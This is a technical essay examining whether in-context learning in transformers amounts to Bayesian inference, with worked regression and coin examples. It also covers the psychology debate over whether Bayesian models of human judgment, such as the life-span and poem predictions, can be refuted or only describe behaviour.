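The link between gradient descent and Bayesian inference predates GPT-3. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) studies MAML, a method that trains a model's starting weights so that a few steps of gradient descent adapt it well to a new task. The paper interprets this training as estimating, from data, a prior shared by all the tasks.

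For linear regression the correspondence is exact. Using an earlier result by Santos, Grant and colleagues show that k gradient steps from a starting point give the most probable value of the coefficients after the data, under a normal prior centred on that starting point. With a single coefficient and noise variance 1, the variance of this prior is:

prior variance = [(1 − step size × sum of x²)^(−k) − 1] / (sum of x²)

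Stopping early corresponds to a narrow prior, because the estimate has had little time to move from its starting value. For the prompt with both examples, the formula gives a prior variance of 1, which is why the two estimates matched. With (1, 2) alone, it gives about 0.29. With three examples, it gives a negative number, so no normal prior centred on zero would produce −1.838.

The prior in this correspondence therefore depends on the inputs in the prompt. But a reasoner's prior over w should be fixed before the data arrive, and here the inputs alone carry no information about w. Two gradient steps match Bayesian inference with a prior variance of 0.29 on one prompt and 1 on another, but no single reasoner with a fixed normal prior would give both answers.

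For nonlinear networks, Grant and colleagues show only that the estimate is a peak of some implied posterior, which may not be its highest peak. Gradient descent also gives a single estimate rather than an average over the posterior. In the regression example, the Bayesian prediction for an input of 3 is a distribution with mean 4 and variance 2.5, while gradient descent gives only the 4. Grant and colleagues point out that a single estimate is a poor substitute for the average when the posterior is not sharply peaked, and they propose a correction that accounts for the posterior's width.

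The formula also applies to the attention layers of von Oswald and colleagues, because it concerns only the numbers that gradient descent produces.

### De Finetti's theorem and the free prior

If the prior can be anything, how much does it mean to call a predictor Bayesian? For exchangeable data, whose joint probability does not depend on their order, a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti gives a precise answer. He proved it for sequences with two possible outcomes, such as coin tosses, and Edwin Hewitt, Leonard Savage and others extended it. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) gives it in this form: if an infinite sequence is exchangeable, there is exactly one prior over distributions p such that

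P(y₁, …, yₙ) = average over p, weighted by the prior, of p(y₁) × … × p(yₙ)

The probability of the next outcome is therefore the one a Bayesian predictor with that prior would assign. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) uses this result to connect learning to predict the next item in a sequence with inferring the hidden process that produced the sequence.

The theorem applies to any device that predicts outcomes one at a time. Multiplying its successive predictions gives the probability it assigns to a whole sequence. If these products never depend on the order of the outcomes, some prior exists for which the device is exactly the Bayesian predictor. For example, a device that gives heads a probability of 0.2 after every sequence of tosses learns nothing, but it is Bayesian with a prior that puts all its probability on a bias of 0.2. So if any prior is allowed, the claim that a predictor is Bayesian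 on exchangeable data rules out little besides order effects.

A predictor can ignore the order of earlier tosses and still assign different probabilities to sequences with the same counts. Suppose a device predicts heads with probability 0.9 if heads lead so far, 0.1 if tails lead and 0.5 if they are level. Shuffling the earlier tosses never changes its next prediction, which depends only on the counts. But it assigns heads-heads-tails a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 and heads-tails-heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025. No prior over the coin's bias can produce this difference, because any such prior gives both sequences the same probability. Shuffling the examples in a prompt and checking that the final answer stays the same is therefore a weaker test than comparing the probabilities of whole sequences in different orders.

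The theorem also has conditions that language models may not meet. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* notes that it applies to a transformer only if the transformer's own joint distribution is exchangeable. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) assumes exchangeability only for the data within a task, and a network trained on such data could still be sensitive to order.

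The theorem also concerns infinite sequences, while prompts have a maximum length. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) defines exchangeability separately for the finite case, where the theorem can fail. If an urn holds one red ball and one black ball and both are drawn, the two draws are exchangeable, but no prior over independent draws gives each colour a probability of one half and two reds a probability of zero. The theorem holds approximately for a short stretch of a much longer exchangeable sequence.

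A Bayesian claim is much easier to refute when the prior is fixed in advance, as it is when researchers design the training tasks. Nobody knows what prior a released model gets from ordinary text, so tests of those models rely heavily on order effects.

### Bayesian averaging in attention layers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, extend the result about perfect predictors and then try to connect it to attention. They assume a more general text source than Xie and colleagues do, with hidden Markov models as a special case. A hidden concept governs how the relation between inputs and outputs develops over the prompt, and the inputs are unrestricted. They prove that a perfectly trained model's prediction equals the average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by the concepts' posterior probabilities, which statisticians call Bayesian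 model averaging.

They note that this holds whatever the network's structure. Yet they also write that the model "first computes a posterior distribution" and then averages over it. This is a claim about the steps of the model's computation, and their proof does not support it, because it is the same kind of identity as before.

The extra loss from not knowing the concept is also bounded. If there are finitely many concepts, all equally likely beforehand, the perfect model's average loss after t examples is at most log(number of concepts)/t higher than that of the concept that fits best in hindsight. With 1,000 concepts and 100 examples, that is about 0.07.

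Zhang and colleagues assume that the outputs depend linearly on features of the inputs, with a normal prior and normal noise. They write the Bayesian average as a modified attention formula that corrects the scores for how similar the examples are to one another. In the regression example, with an input of 3, this formula gives the first example a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1.0, so the output is 0.5 × 2 + 1.0 × 3 = 4.

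Ordinary softmax attention lacks this correction. Applied directly to the same numbers, it gives weights of 0.047 and 0.953 and an output of 2.95. Because its weights are positive and sum to 1, its output cannot exceed 3, the larger of the two values, unless another part of the network rescales it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the two kinds of attention agree, up to a constant factor, as the number of examples goes to infinity. The result doesn't guarantee agreement for a prompt with five examples. They assume that the examples are independent, that keys and values have length 1, that the measure of similarity is a particular bell-shaped function, and that training has found the ideal features. They criticise earlier constructions of gradient descent because these may not match what a trained model does, and the same objection applies to their own construction.

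The paper's last main result drops the assumption of perfect training. It bounds the average distance between the trained transformer's probabilities and the true ones by the sum of two errors. One comes from the limits of what the network can represent and shrinks as layers are added. The other comes from limited training data. The proof assumes that every token always has at least some minimum probability and that training finds the weights with the lowest loss.

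To apply this to in-context learning, they also assume that no prompt is more than κ times as likely in use as in the training data, and κ multiplies the error. For a list of examples that ordinary text almost never contains, κ could be enormous, and the bound would then be too loose to be of much use. Xie and colleagues' theorem addresses this mismatch between prompts and training data, but it assumes that the model fits the training distribution perfectly.

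### How far a network is from the Bayesian predictor

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, measure the distance directly. Their source first picks a type of task, such as linear regression, then a function of that type, and then random inputs with noisy outputs. For squared error, they split the average error of any predictor into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

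The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the predictor's output and the Bayesian predictor's. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for the Bayesian predictor, and no change to the network can reduce it.

In the regression example with only (1, 2) in the prompt and a new input of 3, the posterior variance is 4.5. Two gradient steps predict 1.34, while the Bayesian answer is 3, and the squared difference adds about 2.77 to the expected squared error. This increases the error by about 60%, and the increase measures how badly the compatibility condition fails on this prompt.

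The split is a standard identity that holds for any predictor. The harder theorem bounds the Bayes gap after training. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is the sum of three terms. The first shrinks as the network gets more features, the second is proportional to (number of features)/(prompt length × number of training prompts), and the third is proportional to 1/(number of training prompts). Wakayama and Suzuki assume that inputs and functions are bounded, that test prompts come from the same distribution as training prompts, that training finds the lowest loss, and that the Bayesian predictor changes smoothly with the data.

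This theorem also covers only a simplified network that gives every example equal attention. The network turns each example into a list of features, averages the lists, and passes the average to a second network along with the new input. Wakayama and Suzuki justify this design by noting that the order of exchangeable examples doesn't matter.

But an average doesn't depend on how many times the whole set of examples is repeated. If the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) each appear twice, the average and this network's prediction stay the same, while the Bayesian estimate rises from 1.333 to 16/11 = 1.455. Exact repeats practically never occur when inputs and noise are continuous, so they hardly affect a bound on the average error. They do show that the average gap can be tiny even when the network makes a clear error on a particular prompt.

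A further theorem concerns the Bayesian predictor, so it holds for any architecture. When training mixes several types of task, the probability that the predictor assigns to the wrong types falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided that each new example favours the true type on average and misleading examples are not too extreme. Once that probability is negligible, the remaining error is at most about the lowest worst-case error achievable by a predictor specialised for the true type. Wakayama and Suzuki describe this as the Bayesian predictor converging to the best algorithm for the task. They use "algorithm" to mean a rule that assigns predictions to prompts, which many different sequences of steps could carry out.

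They also consider test inputs that come from a different distribution than the training inputs. In their framework, the posterior variance depends only on the new distribution, and the Bayes gap changes by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two distributions. This gives a mathematical reason to test networks on unfamiliar inputs, because a network that matches the Bayesian predictor only on its training distribution can be far from it elsewhere, as the two gradient steps were when the third example arrived.

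## Human experiments: can a Bayesian model be proved wrong?

A researcher who trains a small transformer chooses its task distribution, and so knows which prior a Bayesian predictor should use. Psychologists who explain human judgment as Bayesian inference can't choose their subjects' priors, so they have to find them some other way. Critics complain that they often infer the priors from the same answers they want to explain.

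### Rational analysis

In the 1960s, psychologists found that people revise their beliefs in the direction Bayes' rule prescribes, but too slowly. In the early 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people often attend to the evidence and neglect the base rate, which is how common the thing was to begin with. After that, few psychologists expected much from Bayesian theories of the mind.

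In 1987, Roger Shepard set out to explain generalization, as when an animal that fell ill after eating one berry avoids another that looks similar. He asked how likely a second object is to share a property of the first. Bayes' rule gives the best answer to that question, and Shepard used that answer to explain patterns that experimenters had already seen in people and other animals.

John Anderson made this into a general method, called rational analysis, in 1990. The researcher describes the problem people face in their environment, derives the best solution, and checks whether people behave like it. If they do, the researcher can explain the behaviour by how well it suits the problem, which answers Marr's "why" question. Anderson analysed memory, categorization, causal learning and problem solving in this way, and others have since applied the method to word learning, speech, movement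 and intuitive physics.

In an experiment published in 2006 that shows how the method works, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a man who is now 39 will live. The hypotheses are the possible life spans, and the prior is their real distribution, which the researchers took from records. The likelihood assumes that the question was equally likely to come up at any age in the man's life, and the prediction is the median of the posterior. People's answers closely matched the predictions on most of the questions, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that everyday judgments follow the same "optimal statistical principles" as perception and memory.

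### Bowers and Davis: assumptions chosen after the data

The psychologists Bowers and Davis argue in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that Bayesian theories can explain almost any behaviour as nearly optimal. A Bayesian model of a decision has a prior, a likelihood and a utility function, which gives the value of each outcome to the person deciding. Bowers and Davis give examples of researchers adjusting each of these to fit results.

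Their example for the prior is an illusion of speed: moving objects look slower when the contrast is low, as in fog. A model from 2002 explains this by assuming that people expect things to move slowly and rely more on this expectation when they can't see well. The modellers admitted they had no direct evidence for the expectation. Later experiments found that fast objects often look faster at low contrast, which is the opposite of what the model implies. The model's defenders replied that a prior that rises again at high speeds would fit such results too.

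Bowers and Davis's example for the likelihood is the Bayesian reader, Dennis Norris's model of word recognition. With its original scheme for representing the letters in a word, which already existed, the model couldn't explain why a brief glimpse of "talbe" helps people recognise "table". Norris and a colleague therefore adopted another scheme, and later argued for a third. The prior also changed. At first it was each word's frequency in the language, but Norris allowed that it could include other influences on reading speed, such as the age at which people learn a word.

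Bowers and Davis's example for the utility function is penalty kicks in soccer. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, yet they nearly always jump early. The researchers who reported this concluded that jumping early is still optimal, because conceding a goal feels worse to a goalkeeper who stood still. Bowers and Davis find this plausible, but they object that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers would have called that optimal too, with a utility function that counts only goals.

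One of their cases concerns a puzzle by Peter Wason, in which people see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7 and choose which to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other". The logically correct choice is A and 7, but people tend to pick A and 2. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed that A and 2 are the most informative cards if A's and 2's are rare. But a review of 65 experiments on a related task, judging whether "2" follows from "if A then 2" and "A", found that the same theory fits only if A's and 2's are fairly common. Oaksford and Chater answered that people interpret the two tasks differently, and that a failed prediction doesn't refute a theory at Marr's computational level, since the steps people use to reason may explain some of their behaviour.

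Bowers and Davis ask whether any result could refute a computational-level theory on those terms. They also ask how much its successful predictions support it if the algorithm might have altered those predictions too.

Bowers and Davis also complain that Bayesian modellers seldom test a rival theory on the same data. For the predictions about life spans, Michael Mozer and colleagues built a rival model in which each person remembers just two relevant cases and has no detailed prior, and it fitted the data equally well. Later experiments, by a group that included Griffiths, favoured the Bayesian model over this one, but Bowers and Davis say that nobody had compared the Bayesian model with a plausible rival. They suggest that students know that life expectancy is about 75, give that answer for anyone younger, and add a few years for anyone older.

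One defence of Bayesian models is that every model in psychology has adjustable parts. Bowers and Davis agree that they do, but reply that Bayesian modellers often claim to have fewer. They add that a computational-level model makes fewer predictions because it does not predict, for example, response times or the effects of brain damage.

### Frameworks and particular models

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that the critics have confused a framework with a model. A model makes specific assumptions about a specific phenomenon, and an experiment can show that it's wrong. A framework is a general perspective and a set of tools for building models. No experiment can directly refute a framework, whether it is Bayesian psychology, evolution by natural selection or the germ theory of disease. The paper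 argues that researchers should judge a framework by whether its models make new predictions that experiments confirm, or keep needing ad hoc repairs.

They admit that Bayesian models have many adjustable parts, but deny that these models have more than their rivals. The builder of a neural network model of the mind chooses the architecture, the learning rule, the starting weights and the training set. The adjustable parts of a Bayesian model are easier to see because the modeller has to write them down. They also list Bayesian papers that do test rivals, including one that compares Bayesian models with seven alternatives.

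The distinction is sound, but it removes some of the support for Bayesian theories as well as some of the criticism. "People are Bayesian" belongs to the framework, so no single successful model confirms it either. The same is true of "in-context learning is Bayesian inference" until someone specifies a prior. The revised account of the speed illusion looks bad by Griffiths, Chater and colleagues' own standard, because its defenders changed the prior to fit a result that the original model got wrong.

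They also say that Bayesian modellers rarely aim to show that people are optimal. Modellers aim to explain behaviour, and comparing it with the optimal solution helps them do so. In their rejoinder, Bowers and Davis (2012) answer that in practice researchers also take a model's success as evidence of optimality. Rahnev and Denison (2018) provide some support for this. They quote several papers that claim people are close to optimal, and note that these claims seem at odds with leading Bayesians' statements that showing optimality is not their goal.

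Griffiths, Chater and colleagues agree with Bowers and Davis that when someone does claim optimality, the assumptions need strong constraints. They offer the 2006 experiment as an example of good practice because its priors came from measured distributions.

### Marcus and Davis: selected tasks and shifting rules

But the 2006 experiment has its own problems. In *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2013) look at another of its questions, which gives the position of a friend's favourite line in a poem and asks how long the poem is. Griffiths and Tenenbaum based their prior on the lengths of real poems, but for the likelihood they assumed that a favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in the poem. Marcus and Davis checked this assumption against a collection of favourite passages and found that it was wrong. The passages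 were mostly first or last lines, with last lines about twice as common as first ones. A model that includes this fact gives very different predictions.

Marcus and Davis's larger complaint is that Bayesian modellers pick tasks that suit their models. In one study, people judged from pictures whether block towers would fall. The model assumed that people apply Newton's laws correctly and err only because they slightly misjudge the blocks' positions, and it predicted their answers well. Marcus and Davis then applied the same model to a balance beam with weights on either side, which depends on the same physics.

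Their *Supplement to "How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?"* works through a case equivalent to three weights at distance 3 on the left and four at distance 2 on the right. The left side goes down, since 3 × 3 = 9 is more than 4 × 2 = 8. To get this wrong, someone applying Newton's laws would have to see the right-hand weights at a distance of more than 2.25. If errors of perception are equally likely in both directions, that happens less than half the time (31% of the time if the typical error is 0.5, for instance). The model's most probable outcome is therefore always the correct one.

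Children and many adults without training in physics do worse, because they just count the weights and so expect the right side to go down. This is good evidence against the general claim that people reason about objects with Newton's laws and noisy eyesight. It's weaker evidence against the tower study, whose participants were MIT students. Marcus and Davis acknowledge that MIT students might also do better on the balance beam. Giving both problems to the same group would test this.

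Another of their cases concerns the decision rule, which turns a person's probabilities into an answer. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman showed people a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and asked them to bet $100 on which one a speaker meant by "blue". "Blue" fits two objects and "circle" fits only one, so "circle" is twice as specific. Frank and Goodman assumed that speakers choose words in proportion to how specific they are. A speaker who means the blue circle would then say "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. A speaker who means the blue square would say "blue" half the time, because "square" also fits two objects. Frank and Goodman combined these numbers with a separately measured prior for how likely each object was to come up. The resulting bets were very close to people's actual bets.

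Decision theory normally recommends a winner-take-all rule instead, which means choosing the best option every time. A speaker who follows this rule always says "circle" for the blue circle, so "blue" can only mean the blue square. The model's predictions depend heavily on who follows which rule. The first row below gives the published model's prediction as Marcus and Davis report it, and the other rows give the predictions after changing the rules.

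| Speaker's rule | Listener's rule | Bet on blue circle | Bet on blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Proportional | $57 | $43 |
| Winner-take-all | Winner-take-all | $0 | $100 |
| Proportional | Winner-take-all | $100 | $0 |

Marcus and Davis point out that the proportional rule fits best but isn't optimal, although the study described its participants as rational. Each model in the table uses Bayes' rule and the same prior, so any of these results could have been taken to show that people are Bayesian here.

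### What each side conceded

Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015), in *Relevant and Robust*, replied on behalf of several of the modellers whom Marcus and Davis had criticised. Marcus and Davis themselves thought the best point in the reply was that the group's work on communication had used the same decision rule throughout. Frank explains in a blog post, *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)* (2014), that he and Goodman had already used the rule in a 2009 paper, on a separate and larger dataset, so they had not picked it to suit the new results. He adds that the model had no parameters fitted to the data, and that his group and at least one other had repeated the experiment with very similar results.

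That rebuts the charge that they adjusted the rule afterwards, at least for this model, but it doesn't explain why people should follow the proportional rule when another one is better. In *Still searching for principles*, their reply to Goodman and colleagues, Marcus and Davis credit Frank and Goodman with consistency but list Bayesian models of other tasks that use other rules. Some choose the most probable answer, some choose answers in proportion to their probability, and some report the median. Two papers on predicting the path of a bouncing ball, with authors in common, use different rules, and one of them has four parameters tuned to the data. Marcus and Davis found no principle for deciding which rule applies where.

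Marcus and Davis make the same point about hypotheses. A study of babies and squeaky toys assumed that the babies were choosing between four hypotheses. They counted 43 that seemed about equally plausible in advance, from which they could build more than 7,500 different Bayesian models.

Frank accepts Marcus and Davis's general principle that a model tested on a single dataset, with assumptions that nobody can check independently, has little value. He reads the rest of their criticism as a request to test his model on more tasks, which he takes as a compliment. Marcus and Davis accept that Bayesian models suit some areas, including many tasks that combine perception and movement, and that other kinds of model are open to the same criticisms. The two sides still disagree about how often Bayesian modellers settle their assumptions before seeing the data, which varies from paper to paper.

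### Three heads in three tosses

The coin makes it possible to calculate how much freedom a modeller gains by leaving a part of the model open. Suppose someone sees a coin come up heads three times in three tosses and says that the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.9. Laplace's rule gives 4/5 = 0.8, so this person doesn't have a uniform prior. A common family of alternatives is the symmetric Beta priors. Each has one parameter, a, and works as if the person had already seen a heads and a tails before the first toss:

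P(heads next) = (heads + a) / (tosses + 2a)

Setting this to 0.9 for three heads in three tosses gives a = 0.375, because 3.375/3.75 = 0.9. A value below 1 means that the person expects coins to be strongly biased one way or the other. The model now fits perfectly, but only because it has one number to adjust and one answer to fit.

But the prior is now fixed, so it also determines the model's other predictions. After a single toss that lands heads, the model has to predict 1.375/1.75 = 0.786. If the person says 0.6, the model is wrong, however well it fitted the first answer.

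A determined modeller could then allow a wider choice of priors:

| Priors allowed | Answers possible after one head, given 0.9 after three |
|---|---|
| Symmetric Beta | 0.786 |
| Any Beta | Between 0.75 and 0.9 |
| Any prior at all | Anything above 0, up to 0.9 |

An unsymmetrical Beta prior has separate numbers for heads and tails, but it still can't produce 0.6 after one head and 0.9 after three. A completely free prior can. Suppose the person thinks there is an 82% chance that the coin lands heads 34% of the time, and an 18% chance that it always lands heads. The predicted probability of heads is then 0.60 after one head and 0.90 after three. This is a strange belief to have about a coin, but Bayes' rule allows it. Even with a free prior, seeing more heads and no tails can never make heads less probable, so someone who says 0.95 after one head and 0.9 after three is not updating any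 prior over the coin's bias.

The strange prior can fail too. Under it, a single tail proves that the coin isn't the one that always lands heads, so the answer must stay at 0.34 even if the next twenty tosses are heads. Asking a few more questions will usually refute a prior invented to rescue a theory, as long as the modeller can't then invent another.

A free decision rule causes the same problem as a free prior. A person might have a uniform prior but exaggerate when answering by raising the odds to a power. After three heads, the odds are 4 to 1, and a power of 1.585 turns them into 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. An answer of 0.9 therefore fits both this person and someone with an unusual prior who answers without exaggerating. After one head, the first person's odds of 2 to 1 become 3 to 1, so they would answer 0.75, while the second would answer 0.786. It would take many careful measurements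 to tell them apart.

### Transfer tests

Asking more questions of the same kind can reveal only so much, because with enough practice and feedback, people can learn the best response to each situation by trial and error, without using a prior. In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) therefore consider near-optimal performance a weak test of whether people combine priors and payoffs as Bayesian theory describes. They propose transfer tests, in which people learn these parts separately and the experimenter then swaps one of them.

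For example, suppose people have to decide whether a faint signal was present on a noisy screen. The best rule is to say yes if the evidence favours a signal by more than a certain ratio:

threshold = [P(no signal) / P(signal)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

In blue rounds, there is a signal 20% of the time and misses and false alarms carry the same penalty, so the threshold is 4. In red rounds, there is a signal half the time and the penalty for a miss is four times the penalty for a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/4. People practise both until they do well. The experimenter then announces a blue round with the red round's penalties. Someone who keeps track of how common signals are and how large the penalties are will move straight to a threshold of 1, while someone who has only learned "be cautious on blue, be generous on red" will need more practice.

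Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy published an experiment on pointing in 2003. People had less than a second to touch a green circle on a screen, which earned them points. A red circle overlapped it, and touching that one lost them nothing, as many points as the green circle earned, or five times as many. Nobody can point precisely at that speed. People practised first, which gave them a chance to learn how much their movements scattered, and the experimenters measured the scatter. They used the scatter and the points to calculate where each person should aim to score the most on average. As the penalty rose, people moved their aim further from the red circle, by roughly the calculated distance, and earned close to the most that their scatter allowed. Their aim did not drift gradually, as it would have if they were learning by trial and error.

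This is stronger evidence than a good fit to practised responses, because the experimenters had nothing left to adjust. It also comes from one of the areas where Marcus and Davis accept that the Bayesian approach works. But in other transfer experiments, some people who look Bayesian in the conditions they have practised don't apply what they learned to a new one, and for them the Bayesian model is wrong.

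Successful transfer rules out the simplest alternative, that the person stored a response for each practised situation, and it extends the range of cases in which their behaviour matches the Bayesian solution. It still doesn't show what steps produced the transfer.

### What was fixed before the data

A Bayesian model can be proved wrong if its author has fixed enough of it in advance. To judge a Bayesian claim, a reader needs to know where the hypotheses, prior, likelihood, payoffs and decision rule came from, and whether anyone chose them after seeing the results. An answer used to set one of these parts is not evidence for the model, so in the coin example the first test is the answer after one head, not the 0.9. The original speed illusion doesn't support the slow-motion prior, because the prior was invented to explain it. The results at high speeds were a test, which the first version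 failed.

Claims about in-context learning need the same list, except for the decision rule. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so a researcher who reads those probabilities directly doesn't have to guess one. Researchers still have to estimate a released model's prior, though, and if the estimate comes from the model's own answers, only its answers to other prompts can test the claim.

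## Human experiments: do Bayesian models explain or only describe?

People's answers can fit a Bayesian model whose author fixed everything in advance, and we may still not know how people arrived at those answers. The 2006 experiment on life spans and favourite lines of poetry is a good example, because other psychologists reran it to find out what produced the fit.

### Group medians and a rule with two memories

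Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates to guess totals from partial values. For example, students guessed the total earnings of a film that had earned $10 million so far, and the total baking time of a cake that had been in the oven for 35 minutes. Each student answered one question about each of five quantities.

The shape of the prior determines how best to guess a total from the amount so far. Life spans roughly follow a normal distribution with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16, so the best guess is about 75 for a young man and a little more than his present age for an old one. Most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums, so the best guess for a film's total is a fixed multiple of its earnings so far. The multiple is about 1.5, which gives $60 million for a film that has earned $40 million. For terms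 in the US House of Representatives, the best guess adds a fixed number of years to the time already served. The film rule would not work for life spans, because it would predict death at 15 for a 10-year-old and at 112 for a 75-year-old.

The students' median answers took all three forms. For five of the quantities, Griffiths and Tenenbaum could not distinguish these medians from the Bayesian predictions, which they had made without adjusting any parameters to fit the answers.

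The students' guesses about pharaohs' reigns were too high. A prior based on real reigns adds about 6.5 years to the time a pharaoh has already ruled. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a typical reign lasted, and the median answer was 30 years. A prior with that median adds about 12.4 years, and it fitted the guesses well. The real distribution of time spent on hold was uncertain, so the researchers chose the prior that best fitted the students' guesses. If the model is right, this prior describes people's expectations about hold times.

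All of this evidence comes from group medians. Under the two-memory rule that Michael Mozer and his co-workers published in 2008, a person recalls two cases, discards any below the value in the question, and answers with the smaller of those left. If none is left, they add a fixed percentage to that value. Someone who remembers men who died at 70 and 89 would predict that a man of 50 will die at 70 and a man of 83 at 89. For a man of 96, they would add the percentage to 96.

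Each such person knows very little, but different people remember different cases, and the median prediction of a large group is close to the Bayesian one. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), whose own experiment in *The Wisdom of Individuals* went against the two-memory rule, acknowledge that the rule fitted the 2006 data more precisely than the Bayesian model did. They also note that the rule fitted life spans very poorly when it used a single percentage for every quantity, so Mozer and his co-workers recommended a separate percentage for life spans. Which percentage suits which quantity is the sort of knowledge that a prior contains.

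So the 2006 data left open both the procedure students used and the function each student was computing. Each student had answered only once per quantity, and the medians could not show any individual's function.

### Using each answer to set the next question

Lewandowsky and colleagues asked 35 people about each of eight quantities 20 times and used each answer to set the next question about that quantity. If someone said that a man of 39 would die at 80, the computer picked a random age between 0 and 80 and later asked about a man of that age.

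If a Bayesian reasoner answers by sampling from its posterior, this method reveals its prior. The reasoner receives a man's present age and draws his age at death from the posterior. The computer receives that age at death and draws a new present age from the likelihood, which becomes the next question. The prior and likelihood of the 2006 model give each pair of present age and age at death a probability, and these alternating draws leave the distribution of pairs unchanged. A long enough chain of questions reaches that distribution from any starting point, and the reasoner's answers then have the same distribution as the prior.

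The two-memory rule produces a different result. Suppose the person who remembers 70 and 89 first hears about a man of 83 and says 89. The next age is between 0 and 89, with a 79% chance of being below 70. Once an age falls below 70, the person says 70, and because no later age can exceed 70, keeps saying it for the rest of the experiment. In simulations of the rule, at least 94% of the simulated people had settled on one answer within ten rounds for five of the six quantities that the researchers analysed, and 77% had for film takings.

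Real people's answers still depended on the number in the question. For film takings, an extra $1 million in the question raised the answer by $0.86 million on average over the last ten rounds, and only one person in 35 showed no rise. The distribution of answers was closer to the Bayesian model's prediction than to the two-memory rule's for four of the six quantities, and the two-memory rule was slightly closer for poems and life spans.

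This is good evidence against a small, fixed set of memories, but it doesn't settle what people do instead, as Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge. Their results also fit someone who has a large store of remembered cases and retrieves a few afresh for each question. This person sets aside the cases that are too small and picks one of the rest at random, with a chance inversely proportional to its size. The weighting serves as the likelihood, because a shorter life has fewer moments at which we could have met the man, so each one is more likely. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. With a large enough store, this person's answers would be indistinguishable in this experiment from those of someone with a full prior, even though the person only remembers cases and never represents a probability distribution.

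The experiment also relies on a different decision rule. In 2006, Griffiths and Tenenbaum calculated the median of the posterior, whereas the argument about chains of questions assumes that people draw an answer at random from it. Both rules give the same group medians but different individual answers. Under the normal distribution for life spans, someone who always gave the median would never predict a death before the age of about 71, while someone drawing at random would eventually predict a death before 60 about one time in six. Lewandowsky and colleagues conclude that people draw at random, but add that they can only infer the prior and the response rule together, because neither is directly observable.

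### The charge of neglecting mechanism

In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love made a broader complaint about attempts to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, with no account of the representations and processes in people's heads. They called this approach Bayesian Fundamentalism and compared it with behaviourism. They also said that modellers seldom measure the environment to which people have supposedly adapted. In their reply to commentators, *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (2011), they ask psychologists to distinguish progress in the mathematics of inference from progress in psychological theory. They favour what they call Bayesian Enlightenment, which combines rational analysis with mechanism.

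In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011) reply that Jones and Love's arguments would be a necessary corrective if there were any Bayesian Fundamentalists, but that there are none. They say that Bayesian psychologists already care deeply about algorithms, representations and neural circuits, pay close attention to the environment and rigorously compare models, as Jones and Love recommend.

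The 2006 experiment supports each side on a different point. Griffiths and Tenenbaum measured the environment, using records of 5,302 films, 1,000 poems and 126 pharaohs, among others. But they proposed no mechanism, and their data couldn't have shown which one people use. Several of the researchers who replied to Jones and Love had already published work on procedures that could approximate Bayesian inference, so the claim that nobody cared about mechanism was too strong. Jones and Love's complaint still applies to any individual model that lacks a mechanism, whatever its author has published elsewhere.

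### Ought, as if, and in the head

Calling people Bayesian can mean that they ought to infer by Bayes' rule, that they behave as if they did, or that their minds actually carry out the updating. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true.

The students' answers about a favourite line of poetry matched the model, even though Marcus and Davis found that the model's assumption about favourite lines is false. The students behaved as if they were reasoning from that assumption, but whether they ought to have answered differently depends on how much they could have known about favourite lines. The same is true of the question about pharaohs, where their answers matched those of a Bayesian reasoner with the wrong prior.

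A Bayesian model's good fit to behaviour doesn't show that people do Bayesian updating in their heads. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) make this point themselves. Exact Bayesian calculation is impractical for most realistic problems, such as recognising objects or interpreting sentences, so they don't take a match with the optimal solution as evidence that people compute it. They regard the match as explaining behaviour in terms of its purpose, which can help explain why natural selection might favour one mechanism over another. They add that evolution need not have selected for Bayesian calculation itself.

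The philosopher David Danks has set a stricter condition. An optimal model explains why people behave as they do only if the behaviour exists because it is optimal, for instance because evolution or learning favoured it for that reason. A psychologist who finds a good fit rarely has evidence about this history, but a researcher studying a transformer trained on artificial tasks knows it.

Frederick Eberhardt and Danks pointed out in 2011 that, under the usual arguments that Bayesian inference is rational, people should choose the option with the highest expected value, but researchers in many experiments count it as support for a Bayesian model when people choose options in proportion to their posterior probability. The chains of questions about life spans are an example. A random draw from the posterior has twice the expected squared error of the posterior mean, so the people in that experiment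 did worse than they could have with the knowledge the model attributes to them. Lewandowsky and colleagues still conclude that people predict "optimally", but their data better support a claim about what people know.

Carlos Zednik and Frank Jäkel (2016) treat Bayesian modelling as a research strategy in which the optimal solution is only a starting point. Researchers use rules of thumb to get from there to testable hypotheses about algorithms and neural mechanisms. One is to borrow a procedure that statisticians use to approximate Bayesian inference, then check whether people make the same errors as the procedure. Zednik and Jäkel think this strategy is productive but offers no guarantees.

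### Deciding on one sample

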